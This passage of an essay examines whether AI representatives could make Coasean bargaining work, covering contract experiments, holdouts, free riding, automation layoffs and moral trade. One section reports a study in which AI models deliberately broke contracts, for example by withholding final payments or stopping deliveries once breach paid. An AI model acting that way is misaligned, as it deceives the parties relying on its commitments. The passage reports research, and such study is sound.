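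With contracts in code, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 61% without a contract. With contracts in ordinary language, both reached it in only 46% of games. Those contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but usually not every square the players needed, and the players proposed only half as many further trades. When they turned down a trade, they nearly always cited the contract.

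On boards where only one player could finish alone, enforcing deals with coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is encouraging for weaker parties, but it may have happened because the stronger player bargained badly. In another version, where players bargained over points instead of steps, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Better models might make such offers more often. Most of the models in the study were also tested only once on each board.

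*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) used more recent models and did not enforce the contracts. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played customers and caterers who negotiated an 11-week supply contract. Ingredient prices could change, food could spoil and deliveries could go missing.

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts would leave at least one side worse off than no deal. Most of these contracts came from the least predictable settings. In one of those settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models rarely added clauses about what to do if something went wrong, and when the researchers told them to add some, the clauses made little difference.

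Sajja and Zimmermann tested whether the models would keep 180 ready-made contracts. In some games, the partner was a program that kept its side of the contract for as long as the model did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of these games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke it first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program that did its best to comply failed to do so in about 3% of games because of bad luck.

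The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain these rates. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning found that 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' breaches were deliberate. Breaking a contract was often profitable. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 6% more as a customer than the program that complied, and Claude Opus 5 earned about 10% more as a supplier.

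The models were instructed only to maximise their own gains, in a game with no courts and no future dealings, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they would do for a principal who wanted to keep her word. When the researchers told them not to break a contract first, or that the parties would deal with each other again, the rates fell sharply, to between 3% and 13%. But these instructions often reduced the models' earnings substantially. With both instructions, the models playing suppliers earned much less than the program that complied. A provider that puts such a rule into its representatives could therefore get much worse results for its users, unless other people can recognise those representatives and prefer to deal with them.

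Escrow would stop customers from withholding payment, the most common trick here, because they would already have handed the money over. It would do less to keep suppliers delivering. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. A deposit that suppliers lose if they stop might prevent that, but suppliers whose food had spoiled would lose it too.

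### Tools that make commitments binding

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to develop tools that could let AI agents make binding contracts without an intermediary. The programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), says that agents could use cryptography or secure hardware to prove that they have bound themselves to a future action. For example, a lender's agent could prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making its decision. Secure hardware can already do some of this, but its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which is still impractical for many uses.

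ARIA hopes to make progress on coordination "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". It plans to test the tools in an Arena where AI agents run small businesses and trade with one another. Agents score points for completing tasks and for respecting their users' security requirements, while some teams only try to make other agents violate those requirements. ARIA says the Arena is due to go live in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

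The thesis lists several risks, including that agents with cryptographic skills could form cartels against people. But it presents credible commitment almost entirely as a way to keep promises. One of its examples is an agent that provably limits the actions it can take. A representative that can't accept less than 70 does exactly that, and so does A when it promises to harm B.

One possible safeguard is for the tools to enforce only commitments that everyone affected has signed. This would rule out the crudest threats, which need only one person's consent, but people could get around it. The person who wants 70 could sign a contract with a friend that obliges her to pay him 1,000 if she accepts less. Both of them have agreed to it, and it binds her as firmly as any program. But the contract helps her only if the other side can see it, so whoever runs the system could see it too and refuse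 to enforce it.

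## Why agreement is harder with many parties

Krier's most ambitious bargains involve a whole street or a whole town. For example, a developer needs every homeowner's consent, or 10,000 residents have to agree on one price for a factory's smoke. AI representatives could let all these people talk to one another at almost no cost, but three problems would remain. One person may hold out for a bigger share, people may stay out of a deal because they would benefit from it without joining, and coalitions may break up if someone offers their members more.

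### Holdouts, free riders and unstable coalitions

Suppose a developer would gain $150,000 from a building that needs the consent of three homeowners. The building would cost Ana $20,000, Ben $30,000 and Carol $40,000 in lost light and views, leaving a surplus of $60,000. Everyone knows all these figures.

The developer pays Ana 40 and Ben 50 for their signatures, then goes to Carol. The 90 is already spent, so her signature is now worth the full gain of 150 to the developer. If she gets 100 for it, the developer has paid 190 for that gain, and a developer who expects this may never start buying signatures.

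Contracts that take effect only if all three owners sign would prevent this, and AI representatives could draft them in seconds. But any owner could still block the deal. Carol could commit to refusing anything below 100, enough to cover her loss and give her the whole surplus. If Ben also tries to get the whole surplus, by refusing anything below 90, the deal fails. This is the clash between stubborn representatives again, and each extra owner makes it more likely.

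A free rider, by contrast, wants the deal to go ahead without them. Suppose a filter on a factory chimney costs $3,500 and is worth $1,000 to each of ten households. Four households could pay $875 each and gain $125 each. None of the four would drop out, because the filter isn't worth its price to only three households. But the six who pay nothing gain $1,000 each, so everyone would rather be one of them. If the ten households decide separately and all reason the same way, there is an equilibrium in which each joins about 10% of the time. Enough households then join to pay for the filter only about 1% of the time.

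Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that people first decide whether to take part in a voluntary agreement, and only those who do then bargain. In their model of a good that everyone shares, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. If the filter cost $3,990, for example, each of the four households would gain $2.50, and a $3 fee for taking part would deter them. Cutting the cost of a negotiation from $10,000 to a few dollars may therefore not be enough.

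AI representatives could make pledges that depend on one another, such as $350 from each household if all ten contribute. That helps if the households really would abandon the filter when one refuses. But nine households could still buy it for $389 each and gain $611 each, so a household that commits to staying out can expect the others to go ahead. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen studied contract negotiations with compulsory and with voluntary participation. All the equilibria they consider are efficient when there are two parties, but when there are more than two and participation is voluntary, there are situations in which none of them is.

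Shutting out people who don't pay doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, consider club goods, such as a private park, which members can close to outsiders. Some people may gain by staying out while others set up the club, then negotiating for access. In some of their examples, the only equilibrium is inefficient, even with clear property rights and no transaction costs.

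Coalitions can be unstable even when everybody takes part. Suppose three neighbours run an association with 100 to share out, and any two of them can decide who gets it. Ana and Ben agree to take 50 each. Carol offers Ben 60 to join her instead, keeping 40 for herself. Ana then offers Carol 50, and so on.

If any two of the three neighbours can leave and take the 100 for themselves, no division will end the bargaining. A stable division would have to give each pair at least 100. The three pairs would then add up to at least 300, and since that counts each neighbour twice, the neighbours would need at least 150 in total. There is only 100. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself, and here it is empty. Faster bargaining would only take the neighbours through more coalitions per second. Something else has to stop the talks, such as a deadline or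 an early binding signature, and whoever controls it has a large advantage.

If the association required all three neighbours to agree, no two could take the money without the third, so any division would be stable. But each neighbour could then block a deal by refusing to agree.

### Krier's bargaining club

Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to deal with holdouts. Each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He says homeowners then do best by entering their true minimum, because exaggerating could make the deal fail and everyone gets the same clearing price, so "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

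Whether he is right depends on the payment rule. The table shows what would happen if Ana, Ben and Carol all entered their true minimums.

| Payment rule | Ana, Ben and Carol get | Developer pays | Is honesty best for the owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets their own entry | 20, 30, 40 | 90 | No |
| Everyone gets the highest entry | 40, 40, 40 | 120 | Not for the highest |
| Each gets the developer's value minus the other owners' entries | 80, 90, 100 | 90 | Yes |
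| Everyone gets 45, fixed in advance | 45, 45, 45 | 135 | Yes |

If owners get what they enter, they will enter more than their minimum. Krier's common price is closer to the rule in the second row, because everyone will accept a single price only if it reaches the highest minimum. Carol's entry sets that price, so she has a reason to raise hers, but Ana and Ben gain nothing by adding a little to theirs. Suppose Carol knows that her entry will be the highest and thinks the developer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. Her best entry is then about 53, so the club asks for 160, and a developer who would have paid 120 refuses.

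Even when the owners are honest, this rule prevents some good deals. A developer who valued the site at 100 could cover all three losses, which add up to 90, but the club would still ask for 120.

The rule in the third row extends the one that would have kept the bar and the woman honest. Ana receives 80 whether she enters 20 or 60, so she can't raise her payment by exaggerating. But the developer and each owner must receive a gain equal to the whole surplus of 60, so the club takes in 90 and pays out 270, and someone would have to supply the other 180. The gap equaled the surplus with one buyer and one seller, but it is three times the surplus with three owners and would be a hundred times the surplus with a hundred.

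As in the bar example, fees could cover the gap only if people who expected to lose by taking part had to join, but Krier wants membership to be voluntary.

A fixed price, as in the last row, balances the books and gives nobody a reason to lie, but everyone must accept it. If each owner independently has a 95% chance of accepting, three owners all accept 86% of the time, ten owners 60% and a hundred owners 0.6%. The developer could raise the price until nearly everyone was sure to accept, but might not be able to afford it.

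When a large group needs unanimous consent, no bargaining rule can make efficient agreement likely. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a proposal that needs everyone's consent, where each person's gain or loss is known only to them and is independent of the others'. They prove, under very mild conditions, that the chance of the group agreeing to an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. They also give an example where this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is efficient.

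Suppose a project would cause each of a hundred owners a loss of anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer can pay 70 per owner. The average loss is about 50, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But each owner knows that their own claim will rarely determine whether the project goes ahead, so claiming a loss of 100 carries little risk. An owner who would lose only 10 will admit it only if they would receive about as much as they would by exaggerating. The developer would therefore have to pay nearly every owner close to 100, which is more than the 70 available for each.

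In Krier's essay, 10,000 residents form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name a collective price for accepting smoke. They may find one another that quickly, but they don't know what the price should be. If they ask each resident for the lowest payment he or she would accept, the answers will be too high. If they pick a figure without asking, some residents will lose more from the smoke than they are paid.

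### Taxing the prices people state

Krier expects some owners to name absurd prices anyway, and proposes two safeguards. One is a tax like the one associated with the economist Arnold Harberger, in which people regularly pay a percentage of the value they claim. Someone who asks $10 million for their consent would pay tax on $10 million. In the usual version, the owner must also sell to anyone who offers the stated price. Without that obligation, owners could state low prices to save tax and raise them when a developer appeared.

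The tax rate has to roughly match the chance of a sale, or people have a reason to misstate their price. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a developer will pay whatever price Carol has stated for her consent, and her true minimum is 40. If the tax is 2% a year, stating 60 costs her an extra 0.4 in tax and brings in an extra 2 on average, so she exaggerates. If the tax is 15%, stating 20 saves her 3 in tax and costs her 2 on average, so she understates her loss and may have to accept a building that harms her by more than she is paid. Only a tax of about 10% gives her no reason to do either. The chance of a sale differs from street to street and is hard for anyone to know.

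Even a correct rate would tax honest people for having strong needs. Carol would pay 4 a year and Ana 2, although neither had exaggerated. A family whose child has asthma would pay more than its neighbours every year because smoke harms it more. If it couldn't afford the tax, it would have to state a lower price and give up some of its protection. Krier's alternative penalty, reducing the voting weight of "chronic hyper-bidders", has the same fault, because someone who always asks for a lot may be ill rather than bluffing.

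The other safeguard protects outsiders. When homeowners block a building, would-be tenants miss out on lower rents, and few of them know it. Krier wants AI representatives to add up such losses and charge them to any coalition that vetoes a project. He also suggests that people who would benefit from the project could bargain directly with the holdouts.

Requiring vetoers to pay changes the starting rights. Homeowners who must pay to say no don't really hold a veto, even if it is reasonable to take it away from them. Exaggeration would also return, because the tenants' losses are private information and their representatives could get them more money by inflating those losses. If the tenants instead had to pay the owners to accept the building, free riding would return, because each tenant could leave the paying to the others.

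### What majority consent gains

Dropping unanimity is the simplest way to defeat holdouts. If 90 of the 100 owners are enough, and each still has a 95% chance of accepting, the project gets through about 99% of the time instead of 0.6%. Having one vote in a hundred is very different from being able to block the project alone, so an owner gains little by holding out. *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2013) studies how rights affect whether bargaining is efficient.

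Majority approval can leave the minority worse off. Suppose two of the three homeowners can approve the building. The developer offers Ana and Ben 31 each and Carol nothing. The proposal passes, and Carol loses 40. Even a developer who gained only 70 from the building could make these payments and keep 8, although the three owners lose 90 in total before any payments. A majority can therefore approve projects whose losses exceed their gains. Requiring unanimity would prevent this if every owner knew their own interests and voted for them.

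A rule that every owner must get the same payment would stop that project. To win Ben's vote, the developer would have to pay each of the three owners 30, or 90 in total, and the project brings in only 70. But equal payments don't protect someone with unusual needs. If Carol's loss were 200 because dust from the site would aggravate a lung disease, a developer with 150 to spend could win the vote by paying each owner 31, even though the owners' losses would total 250.

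Majority rule also brings back unstable coalitions. If any two owners can approve the building, Carol can offer to accept less than Ben, and Ben can then undercut her. The developer benefits from this competition, and the owners may be paid little more than enough to cover their losses.

A reasonable compromise would require a large majority, equal basic payments and extra compensation for anyone who can document an unusual loss, for example with a doctor's report on a lung disease. It would rely on documents and independent assessments instead of stated prices, so it wouldn't need to get people to be honest about their private feelings. It would also bring back some of the officials and general rules that Krier hoped to do without. He acknowledges that easier coordination might let minorities hold majorities hostage and says that preventing this will require "clever mechanisms".

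### Layoffs and the missing party

Sometimes the people bargaining aren't the ones who suffer the harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines this with a model of firms that replace workers with AI. It considers the idea of giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for her.

In the model, identical firms sell to the same customers, some of whom are the firms' own workers. Each firm decides once, at the same time as the others, what share of its jobs to automate. AI is cheaper than a worker, but each additional job is harder to automate. Laid-off workers recover only part of their income, so they spend less, and all the firms share the lost sales equally. Wages are fixed, and the owners spend none of their profits in the sector.

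Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use an example with seven firms. If the wage is 100, automating a job saves 70 before the cost of integrating the AI. The laid-off worker then spends less, which costs the seven firms a total of 35 in sales, but her former employer loses only 5 of that. Each firm therefore keeps automating until integrating the AI for the next job would cost 65, which happens when it has replaced 65% of its workers. If it also counted its rivals' losses, it would stop at 35%.

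Their profit formula gives the following gains, compared with a world in which nobody automates.

| What the firms do | One firm's gain per original job |
|---|---|
| All seven automate 35% | 6.1 |
| It automates 65%, the other six 35% | 10.6 |
| All seven automate 65% | 1.6 |
| It automates 35%, the other six 65% | −2.9 |

Each of the seven firms gains by automating 65%, whatever the others do, but they would all earn more if they all stopped at 35%. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the workers lose from it too.

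Now suppose that each worker's AI representative bargains with her employer for severance pay. This makes layoffs more expensive, and because she spends part of the money, it also reduces the harm to other firms. With severance of 20 per job, the gap between what each firm chooses and what would be best for the firms together shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 21. Closing the gap would take severance of 70, enough to replace all of her lost income. But the firm saves only 70 by automating her job, so it wouldn't automate at all.

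Better bargaining inside the firm can't fix this, because the harm the firm ignores falls on the owners of rival firms, who take no part in the bargaining. The rivals' remaining workers don't take part either, and because wages are fixed in the model, they suffer no direct loss. Even if every worker in the sector had an excellent, loyal representative, the firms would still automate too much.

An agreement among all seven firms would include everyone whose losses the firms ignore. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that such a deal would collapse, because any member could raise its gain from 6.1 to 10.6 by breaking it. They also say that each firm's harm to any one rival is small, that firms can't see how much their rivals have automated, and that layoffs are hard to reverse once someone has cheated. They conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs.

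That conclusion is too strong. The Coase theorem assumes that people can enforce their agreements, and Coase counted the cost of checking compliance as a transaction cost. If secure hardware or outside auditors could verify how much each firm automates, a contract with penalties could remove the gain from cheating.

Free riding is the better objection, since it applies even to a perfectly enforced contract. Suppose six firms sign and the seventh stays out. The six do best by automating 40%, and the outsider automates 65%. By the same formula, the outsider gains 9.1 and each member gains 4.8. The outsider would have gained only 6.1 by signing, so every firm would prefer to be the one that stays out. The six could threaten to cancel the contract unless the seventh joins, but cancelling would leave each of them with 1.6 instead of 4.8, so they would have to bind themselves to the threat in advance.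 Competition authorities might also object to the whole arrangement as a cartel.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job equal to the harm done to other firms, which would be 30 in this example. The tax authority could require firms to report how much they automate, and no firm could opt out.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If laid-off workers soon moved to better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little instead of too much. Falling wages, or owners who spend their profits in the sector, would narrow the gap but wouldn't usually close it. The model also leaves out much of what customers gain if AI makes goods cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a structural weakness, not a crisis already under way, and no data yet show how large the effect is.

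*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a published reply. It considers local service firms that either keep a full team working with AI or use AI to replace part of the team. A full team costs more but earns more from each additional customer, because people can customise and check the work. It therefore pays for itself when the market is large, which happens when other firms keep their workers.

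An example with invented figures shows how this changes the result. Automating half its team's work saves a firm 50, but a full team earns it an extra 0.3 per unit of local demand. If all firms keep their teams, demand is 200 and the extra earnings are 60, which is more than the 50 saved by automating, so no firm wants to automate. If all of them automate, demand falls to 160 and a full team would earn only 48 extra, which is less than 50, so no firm wants to rehire. Both situations are stable, and firms may end up in the worse one because each expects the others to automate.

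Here, talking could help a great deal. The firms wouldn't need penalties, because each would want to keep its team once it was confident that the others would keep theirs. AI representatives that could quickly exchange believable plans might be enough. But in Banerjee and Wang's model, the layoff trap is the case where this feedback is too weak. In their illustrative calculations, when AI needs substantial human help, every firm does best by keeping its full team. Highly autonomous AI creates the two stable situations, and still more autonomous AI makes automation the best choice whatever other firms do. If they are right, easier bargaining could help during a transition but stop helping as the technology improves.

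### What fishing villages can teach AI representatives

Many groups manage to share resources without a central planner. Krier cites Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities govern fisheries, forests and other resources through their own local rules. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who had fought over the best spots. They listed the fishing sites, assigned each boat a starting site by lot and had the boats move along one site a day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter.

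These cases show that large gains are possible without a price for everything. They also avoid the problem Mailath and Postlewaite identified, because neither rule requires people to report how much they value anything. A lottery doesn't use that information, and neighbours can see how much hay a farmer has. A fisher in Alanya also had good reason to make sure nobody else was at his site on his day, so enforcement took very little effort.

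Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that suited local conditions, monitoring, and penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders. The people affected could usually help change the rules. Such arrangements involve much more than a single bargain, and they depend on people who expect to deal with one another for decades. Members of a new coalition of 10,000 strangers may not expect that.

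AI representatives could still extend some of these advantages to larger groups. They could find everyone the smoke affects, draft several rules for dividing compensation and show each resident what each rule would pay them. A rule based on measured pollution at each address would be harder to manipulate than one based on the least compensation residents say they would accept. The representatives could then collect votes and later monitor the factory's emissions. Such a coalition would especially help the favela residents in Krier's example, who today may have no practical way to organise before the factory gets its permit.

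It could also stop the factory from playing residents off against one another. If the factory needs signatures from half the households, it can offer the poorest ones a small sum and warn each that the others are about to sign. Representatives that compared offers in real time could expose the tactic, and the residents could agree not to sign for less than a set amount. But the factory's representative could work just as quickly to break up the coalition by finding a household with a loan payment due soon and offering it slightly more than its share.

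## Whether bargaining can settle conflicts of values

A factory owner and a neighbour want different things for themselves, and money can compensate either of them for what they give up. Ann and Ben, by contrast, disagree about right and wrong. Ben thinks eating meat is a serious wrong, and Ann sees nothing wrong with it. Ann thinks people in rich countries have a duty to help the very poor, while Ben feels no such duty.

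Ann and Ben could make a deal instead of arguing for years. Ann gives up meat, losing 2 in pleasure and convenience, and Ben values this at 5. Ben gives to a charity that fights poverty, losing 3, and Ann values this at 6. Ann gains 4 by her own values and Ben gains 2 by his, though neither has changed the other's mind.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a moral trade, meaning a trade that is possible because the parties hold different moral views. Ord points out in *Moral Trade* (2015) that economists already count moral wishes among people's preferences, but that hardly any markets exist for them.

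The two gains don't add up to 6 in any useful sense, because Ann's numbers measure how good the world is on her view and Ben's measure it on his. Ord doubts that there is a sensible way to add them. So we can't say that Ann got two-thirds of the surplus, and we can't apply the rule of equal gains, which works well for money, because it requires comparing the two gains.

### Trading with an opponent

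Ann and Ben care about different things, which makes a deal easy. Ord's second case involves two people on opposite sides of one issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one supporting it. If the charities are equally effective, the gifts cancel out. Both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam.

The deal can survive considerable disagreement about the facts. Suppose each donor thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the two opposing gifts as worth a net $500 to their own side. They should still trade if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. Ord imagines a market where donors post offers, such as cancelling each of their dollars against 80 cents pledged to the other side. AI representatives could match such offers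 continuously.

Sometimes no single plan is better for both sides than acting alone. Suppose two friends each have a project that would do 5 units of good, by their own estimate, if they spent Sunday on it alone. If they team up on one project, the friend whose project it is values the day at 9 and the other values it at 4. The other friend would refuse, since working alone is worth 5 to them. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each expects 6.5. Ord's other solution is for the friend whose project is chosen to move some of their donations to the other's favourite charity, which will usually suit both better than the coin toss.

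### Why people rarely do it

Ann and Ben each have to trust that the other is keeping the deal. Ord calls this factual trust, and the usual remedies work fairly well. Ben can show his donation receipts, and Ann could put money into escrow that she loses if someone catches her eating meat.

Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Ben also has to believe that Ann wouldn't have given up meat without the deal, because otherwise he pays 3 for nothing. Contract law can't help him, and Ann herself may not know what she would have done. Her AI representative could show Ben's what she bought last year, which is better evidence than people usually have. But if people can earn money from such records, someone who is about to become vegetarian has a reason to keep buying meat until someone offers to pay them to stop.

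Ord recognises that people might even start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop, much as the bar might play music to an empty room on Mondays. He expects little harm from this, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. But this assumes that the people making offers can see the harm. Ben counts one new vegetarian as a success, while people holding out for payment look to him like ordinary meat eaters.

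There are few real examples so far. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair let thousands of people offer to swap votes. A supporter of the Green candidate Ralph Nader in a close state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations meant for the two main parties and send the matched money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on its request for legal advice.

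Cheap AI representatives should produce many more moral trades if such trades are rare because of legal trouble and because partners are hard to find, but not if they are rare because people don't want to bargain over their principles.

### How much trade could achieve

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill make the most ambitious case for moral trade in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask how a far richer future, with AI much more capable than people, could turn out nearly as good as possible. They doubt that most people will come to agree on morality, even with excellent AI advice, and think a very good future is more likely to come from trade between people who still disagree.

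In one example, most people would be content with a pleasant, recognisably human society, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they value.

Trade can also help when two groups want to use the same resources. Suppose one group values only bliss, the other values only wisdom, and each controls 50 units of resources. If they work separately, each gets 50 units of value by its own standard. If they pool their resources to build one society whose members are both blissful and wise, and it achieves 90% of what each group could have achieved with all 100 units, each gets 90. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views resource-compatible.

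Groups that seem similar may have less to gain from bargaining with each other. Suppose two religions each hold half the resources and both want temples, but they worship different gods. If each values a shared temple at only 40% of one devoted to its own god, pooling their resources would give each 40 instead of 50, so they wouldn't do it. Either religion would probably find it easier to reach a deal with an environmentalist.

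Moorhouse and MacAskill attach several conditions:

- Some people with power must hold the correct moral view and be willing to spend most of their resources on it. They could be a small minority.
- Their view must be one that others can help to satisfy cheaply. Views on which twice the resources are always twice as good leave much less room for compromise, since nobody with such a view ever has enough.
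- Nobody may carry out threats on any scale, because even a small share of resources spent on making the world worse could cancel most of the good.
- Power must not belong to a few people, and majorities must not ban things that only minorities value.

They also warn that timing matters. Many people would be satisfied with a modest share in a bargain struck today, because their most urgent wants are cheap to meet. Once everyone is rich and those wants are met, what people still want may be much harder to share.

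The argument is persuasive where each side can take its portion and leave the other alone, but many moral conflicts aren't like that. A vegetarian who thinks that killing animals is close to murder wouldn't feel that she had got nearly everything she valued if the other side filled its own galaxy with slaughterhouses. She cares as much about what happens there as at home. She could still offer something in return for fewer slaughterhouses, but she would have to give up a lot, and she might refuse on principle.

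### Values without a price

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for an exchange of something people hold sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars to save a sick boy or to meet the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two sick children, which Tetlock calls a "tragic trade-off", they thought better of him if he took a long time.

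This is awkward for a system that works by calculating prices. Suppose a developer asks what a family would take for the plot where their parents are buried. If the family's AI representative works out a figure before declining, it gives the answer they wanted, but they may find the calculation itself disgraceful. A representative would do better to record such things as closed to offers, without estimating a price.

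The difference between taboo and tragic trade-offs also suggests which moral trades people might accept. Ann gives up something for animals and Ben gives up something for the poor, so each can see the trade as one good cause helping another. Paying Ann cash to stop eating meat is the same kind of trade in Ord's theory, but it may feel more like a bribe. Ord mentions a virtual currency that people could exchange only for moral services, partly to ease this discomfort. The currency would work only as long as nobody found a way to sell it for dollars.

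Some refusals are bluffs, and others soften when the offer changes. Tetlock found that some opponents of a market in human organs relaxed their objections after hearing that it would save lives and that the poor would get help buying them. But the family with the graves may refuse in the same words as a speculator who pretends to love his parking lot. Krier's tax on extreme prices would penalize the family even though its refusal is sincere.

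Krier says his system cannot price "the non-negotiable", but he is talking about catastrophic weapons. He doesn't say what should happen to most people's non-negotiable values, which concern much smaller matters.

### Wishes about how other people live

A woman who lives above a bar objects to its music because it keeps her awake. A man across town who can't hear the music might also pay to close the bar, because he thinks nobody should drink. In a market for permissions, both wishes count as bids, and his may be larger.

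In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen found a contradiction between taking such wishes seriously and leaving people free in their private lives. His often retold example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more.

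| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | Best | Worst |
| Prude reads it | Middle | Best |
| Lewd reads it | Worst | Middle |

A liberal society lets each man decide what he reads. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", and a society that respects unanimous preferences must rank them that way too. As Econlib, an economics website, explains, these rankings form a circle. Whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher.

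Supporters of bargaining reply that the two men can sign a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. If each man simply used his freedom, Lewd would read it, and both men like that outcome less. On this view, liberty means that the two men start with certain rights, and trading those rights is not illiberal. The circle disappears because society never has to rank the outcomes.

The contract is hard to keep, however. Once Lewd has given up his copy, Prude would prefer not to read the book, so somebody has to check that he does. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a blog discussion of the paradox, points out that the state would have to enforce the deal, and concludes that the law can't avoid making value judgements. For example, a court that ordered Prude to read the book would be taking a side on what people may sell.

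Such contracts are rare partly because it is hard to check what someone reads in bed. AI could make checking easier. Lewd's representative could quiz Prude's on the plot, or ask the reading app for a log. That would strengthen the contractual reply, because the deal could be enforced. But it would also bring contractual supervision into parts of life that are private today mostly because watching them is too much trouble.

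Courts could refuse to enforce contracts about what adults read, wear or believe. People could still make these deals on trust, as Ann and Ben might, but a lender or a landlord couldn't demand one and then enforce it in court. This would rule out a few harmless bargains, but that seems a minor drawback. The rule won't settle every case, because people disagree about what is private. Ann may think her dinner is her own business, while Ben thinks it also concerns the animal.

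### What a hateful wish should count for

Suppose ten households would each pay $100 a month to keep a family of another religion out of a flat on their street. The family would pay $600 a month more for this flat than for the next best one. The landlord takes the $1,000 from the neighbours and leaves the flat empty, which costs him nothing because he was about to use it for storage.

This is a success by the usual standard. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) explains that economists who study the law normally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and judge laws by that measure.

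A dollar the neighbours would pay out of hostility therefore counts as much as a dollar the family would pay for a home, and the neighbours would pay more in total.

Equal votes wouldn't help the family either, since ten households outvote one. A system that measured how strongly people felt might make things worse, because hatred can be intense.

One remedy is to exclude some preferences. Dworkin argued for excluding preferences about what other people should have. That would exclude the neighbours' preferences, but also Ann's wish for the poor to have more, which would leave little room for moral trade. The economist John Harsanyi proposed excluding only hostile preferences, such as malice, envy and sadism, so Ann's wish would still count but the neighbours' preferences would not.

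Harsanyi's filter seems right in principle. A wish for someone to be worse off or have fewer rights, however strong, should not count in deciding what happens to that person. Compensating people for giving up such a wish would also reward them for having it and give others a reason to claim they have it too.

In practice, the neighbours will say they are worried about parking. Their AI representatives may know the real reason, but a loyal representative won't volunteer it, and few people would want one that reported their motives to the authorities. It is more reliable to prevent the neighbours from bargaining over who rents the flat. If the law forbids landlords to turn people away because of their religion, and voids any payment to do so, nobody has to investigate the neighbours' motives unless there is evidence of such a payment.

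### When money backs a moral view

Most moral views aren't hateful, but bargaining still gives more weight to those that rich people hold. In another version of Ord's gun control case, Christopher plans to give $10,000 to one side of the fight over a bill, and Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to the other. They agree to send $1,000 each to Oxfam instead. Christopher still has $9,000 to spend on the bill and Rebecca has nothing, so his advantage is the same as it was before the trade.

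As with smoke, what people can pay depends on their wealth, but the objection is stronger here. A rich man who outbids a poor one for a painting only gets a painting, but if he pays a thousand people to change how they eat or vote, his opinion shapes other people's lives, and his wealth is no evidence that his opinion is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument has the same weakness, since they weight views by the power of the people who hold them. If a few people hold nearly all of the power, the correct view may not be represented in the bargaining.

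### Parties who can't appoint a representative

In Krier's example of the child with asthma, the child breathes the fumes and the parents receive the fee. Most parents would set the price high. But a parent who is behind on the rent might set it low, and a representative loyal to that parent would do as asked.

Courts already appoint guardians for children whose interests conflict with their parents', and a child's AI representative could answer to such a guardian. The representative could also give the child's views more weight as the child grew older. Once they grow up, children can at least object to what others agreed for them.

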